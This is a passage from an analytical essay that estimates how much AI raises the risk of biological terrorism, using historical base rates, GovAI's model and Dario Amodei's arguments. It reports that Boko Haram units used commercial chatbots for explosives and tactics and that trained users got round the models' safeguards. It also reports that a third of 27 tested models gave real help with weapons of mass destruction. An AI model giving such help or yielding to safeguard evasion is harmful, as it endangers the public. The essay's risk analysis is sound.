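or about one every 22 years. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the past 25 years contain one attack by such a person, and even he did not use a contagious agent. Lowering the estimate again because few biologists become terrorists would count the same fact twice.

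### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists already use AI, though not for CBRN weapons as far as anyone knows. The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both the group's factions had set up units that asked commercial chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, had trained selected commanders. The former members said AI had helped with explosives, tactics and reviews of past attacks, and that trained users could get round the models' safeguards.

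Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine. But some of the people Juelich interviewed were open to mass-casualty weapons, and she regards the findings as a warning about chemical and biological weapons as well, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

The study relies on the memories of former members. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the attacks or claim that it made any of them possible. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of her interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of what the former members described involved models older than today's.

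Even so, the interviews weaken the argument that terrorists are too cautious to try new methods. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If AI makes an unfamiliar method less likely to fail, terrorists have less reason to avoid it. So far, though, Boko Haram seems to have used AI to make the kinds of weapon it already had more effective.

Lone attackers have done much the same. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas after consulting ChatGPT (Breaking Defense). Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 for describing scenarios of gun violence. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases fit the view that people use AI for the kind of violence they already had in mind, but they don't rule out that someone would choose a virus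 if making one became easy.

### The case for a small discount

If successful attacks have been rare because they are difficult, and AI removes that difficulty, the past record is a poor guide to future risk. Suppose the risk of a successful biological attack is 0.15 percent a year. That could mean that two people try every year, each with a 0.075 percent chance of success, or that one person tries every 333 years with a 50 percent chance. The record of successful attacks would look the same in both cases. If AI then makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, up to a limit of 100 percent, the annual risk rises to 1.5 percent if attempts are frequent but only to 0.3 percent if they are rare.

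Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to make biological weapons and failed, so the difficulty of making them probably explains much of why the warnings did not come true. This is why Bergen, who accepts that the warnings after 2001 were hype, still expects AI to increase the risk. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

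*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper about when developers should treat a model as dangerous, makes a similar point with a formula. It calculates expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm a success would do, and it predicts that AI will mostly affect the chance of success. It adds that automated laboratories may turn some physical obstacles into problems of information, which AI can solve more easily. Even past failures that had little to do with a lack of knowledge would then be a less reliable guide to future risk.

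The quiet record also hardly tests an estimate as low as GovAI's, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Allison, 2004 | 6.7% | 18% |
| GovAI without new AI, top of its range | 1.4% | 70% |
| GovAI with AI | 1.05% | 77% |
| GovAI without new AI | 0.15% | 96% |

Twenty-five years without an attack would be rather surprising if Allison's figure were right, but expected if GovAI's were. The estimate with AI is only for comparison, because models this capable did not exist for most of those years.

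If GovAI's estimate, which ranges from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 25 quiet years alone should lower its median by about a tenth and its mean by about a fifth. Any larger discount must come from evidence about particular steps, such as how many people try.

### Amodei on skill and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that people with one usually lack the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined scientist with a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't do the science. Amodei thinks this has protected people until now, and that AI will undo the protection because it could give the loner the scientist's ability.

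GovAI assumes nearly the opposite, that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates. On that assumption, new AI would raise the risk from 0.16 to 0.68 percent a year, or about fourfold. If PhDs are instead a tenth as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack, it would raise the risk from 0.04 to 0.45 percent, or more than tenfold. Both calculations assume that AI doesn't change how many people try. So if Amodei is right, the risk has been lower than GovAI thinks, but the past is an even worse guide to the risk once AI can help.

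The evidence for Amodei's view is mixed. He treats Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as rare exceptions, and there have been few like them. But terrorists as a group are not badly educated. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied 335 of them and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. Engineers lack a virologist's training, but many terrorists are still not the unskilled loners Amodei has in mind.

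Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that people may not want to use AI's help with a biological attack. An epidemic could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. He considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and some ideological terrorists are very patient.

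Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" added up across millions of people and a few years. This can't be scored because it has no probability or deadline, and his remark that someone will do it "sooner or later" is no easier to disprove than Laqueur's "almost certainly". If "a serious risk" meant an even chance within five years, that would be about 13 percent a year, 12 times GovAI's estimate of the annual risk with AI. Amodei may mean far less, and the failed forecasts of the 2000s are a good reason not to assume a number that high.

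### Are industry warnings more credible?

AI leaders, whom Bergen finds more believable than politicians, know things that outsiders don't, such as the results of unpublished tests. Tenet had inside knowledge too, and his access to secret intelligence made his claims about al-Qaeda and Iraq more persuasive, but not all of them were true.

The companies have reasons to play down the risk as well as to exaggerate it. A company that says its product could help terrorists invites regulation, which Brobst thinks the leading developers want to avoid. Amodei writes that the filters Anthropic uses to block requests about biological weapons account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay this if it thought the danger was imaginary.

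A company that warns that its model is dangerous also advertises how capable the model is. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing their filters, and he thinks it may soon be time for a law on this particular risk. Such a law could help Anthropic by imposing the same costs on its rivals. But he has also supported exempting smaller companies from transparency laws, which makes it less likely that he simply wants to keep newcomers out. Fortune (2026) notes that he has warned about biological and chemical weapons for years, so he didn't invent the concern for his latest essay. However, Allison was also consistent, and he overestimated the risk.

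Outside tests are a better guide to whether an estimate should be discounted than guesses about motives. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with models from the same period. Its result is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling, although Anthropic may have measured different tasks.

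The strongest reason to trust AI warnings more than those of 2003 is that outsiders can test a chatbot, whereas they couldn't inspect al-Qaeda's laboratory before the war in Afghanistan. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction and reported in July 2026 that a third gave real assistance. Byman and Subrahmanian want an independent body to test the safeguards against such help, which would make companies' claims easier to check.

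But repeated tests add credibility only to claims about capability. Amodei's claim that many dangerous people would use such help is mostly a judgement about why people become terrorists, and running an AI company doesn't make him an expert on that.

### A discount for each factor

A formula quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) separates the questions that warnings tend to run together:

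chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm.

Capability evaluations mainly help estimate the first term. The history of terrorism is most useful for estimating how often people would misuse a capability, and it also shows how often attackers fail for reasons other than ignorance.

Such failures are common. GovAI cites one study in which 26 percent of lone attackers revealed specific plans, and another in which 76 percent leaked information of some kind. Only a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and about a tenth of those in the United States killed anyone. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, ten succeeded. GovAI concluded from such evidence that about 20 percent of ordinary people would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but it used higher figures for people able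 to make a virus. Those higher figures are harder to justify if AI has helped less capable people through the laboratory work. Twenty percent therefore seems reasonable for novices, though it may be too low for people with PhDs.

GovAI also assumes that AI would double the number of people outside the PhD group who try. History gives little support for this. Biotechnology has spread widely since 2000, while the number of recorded CBRN plots and attacks has slowly fallen.

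The public record would also support a lower starting rate of attempts, since GovAI's rate for science graduates is three times what its historical cases suggest. But those cases are an incomplete count, because governments don't publicise every plot. In the United States, GovAI found about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists thought that more than ten people a year intended to use it. The public record therefore justifies cutting GovAI's rate by about two-thirds at most.

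The table applies these changes to GovAI's scenario with AI. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above.

| Change | Yearly risk with AI | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13% | None |
| 20% of those who can make the virus overcome the other obstacles | 0.76% | 1.5 times |
| AI does not increase the number who try | 0.42% | 2.7 times |
| A third as many people try | 0.14% | 8 times |

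The easiest figure to defend is 0.42 percent, because the last cut doesn't account for attempts that never became public. It is somewhat below the GovAI reviewers' median of 0.6 percent.

Even with the full discount, AI still makes an epidemic about six times as likely, because the same assumptions lower the risk without new AI from 0.16 to about 0.02 percent a year. At 0.14 percent a year and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is about 3,500 deaths a year. That figure depends heavily on GovAI's assumptions about how often a released virus would spread and how many people it would kill, and the record of terrorism provides little evidence about either.

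None of these changes affects the estimated share of people who could make a virus with AI's help, because Aum's failures in the 1990s don't show how well a 2026 model can teach a beginner. Novices' poor performance in the 2025 trial may be a good reason to lower that estimate too, but the trial used old models, and the next trial could remove that reason.

### What would change the discount

New laboratory trials could change the discount fastest. If novices with the latest models still did no better than novices with only the internet, the discount should remove most of GovAI's estimated increase. If novices with the models were five times as likely to succeed as those without, it would be hard to justify cutting GovAI's laboratory figures because of the older result.

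Evidence from real plots would matter too. The discount should shrink if an unskilled person using AI got much further than earlier amateurs, or if Boko Haram's AI units began working on biological weapons. It should grow if capable models without safeguards were freely available for several years and the number of attempts did not rise.

More years without an epidemic would add very little evidence, because even if GovAI's estimate of the risk with AI is right, the chance of ten more years without one is about 90 percent. Counting attempts would be more useful. If GovAI's rates apply to everyone in its three groups, about five people a year would spend at least a month on an epidemic weapon once AI could help, twice as many as before.

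AI companies can see some of these people in a way that police watching Aum in the 1990s could not. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting. If companies published how many users seriously sought help with biological weapons, and independent auditors checked the numbers, estimates of the rate of attempts would depend less on guesswork. The count would still miss anyone who ran a model on their own computer. In May 2026, CSIS found 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download from a single website.
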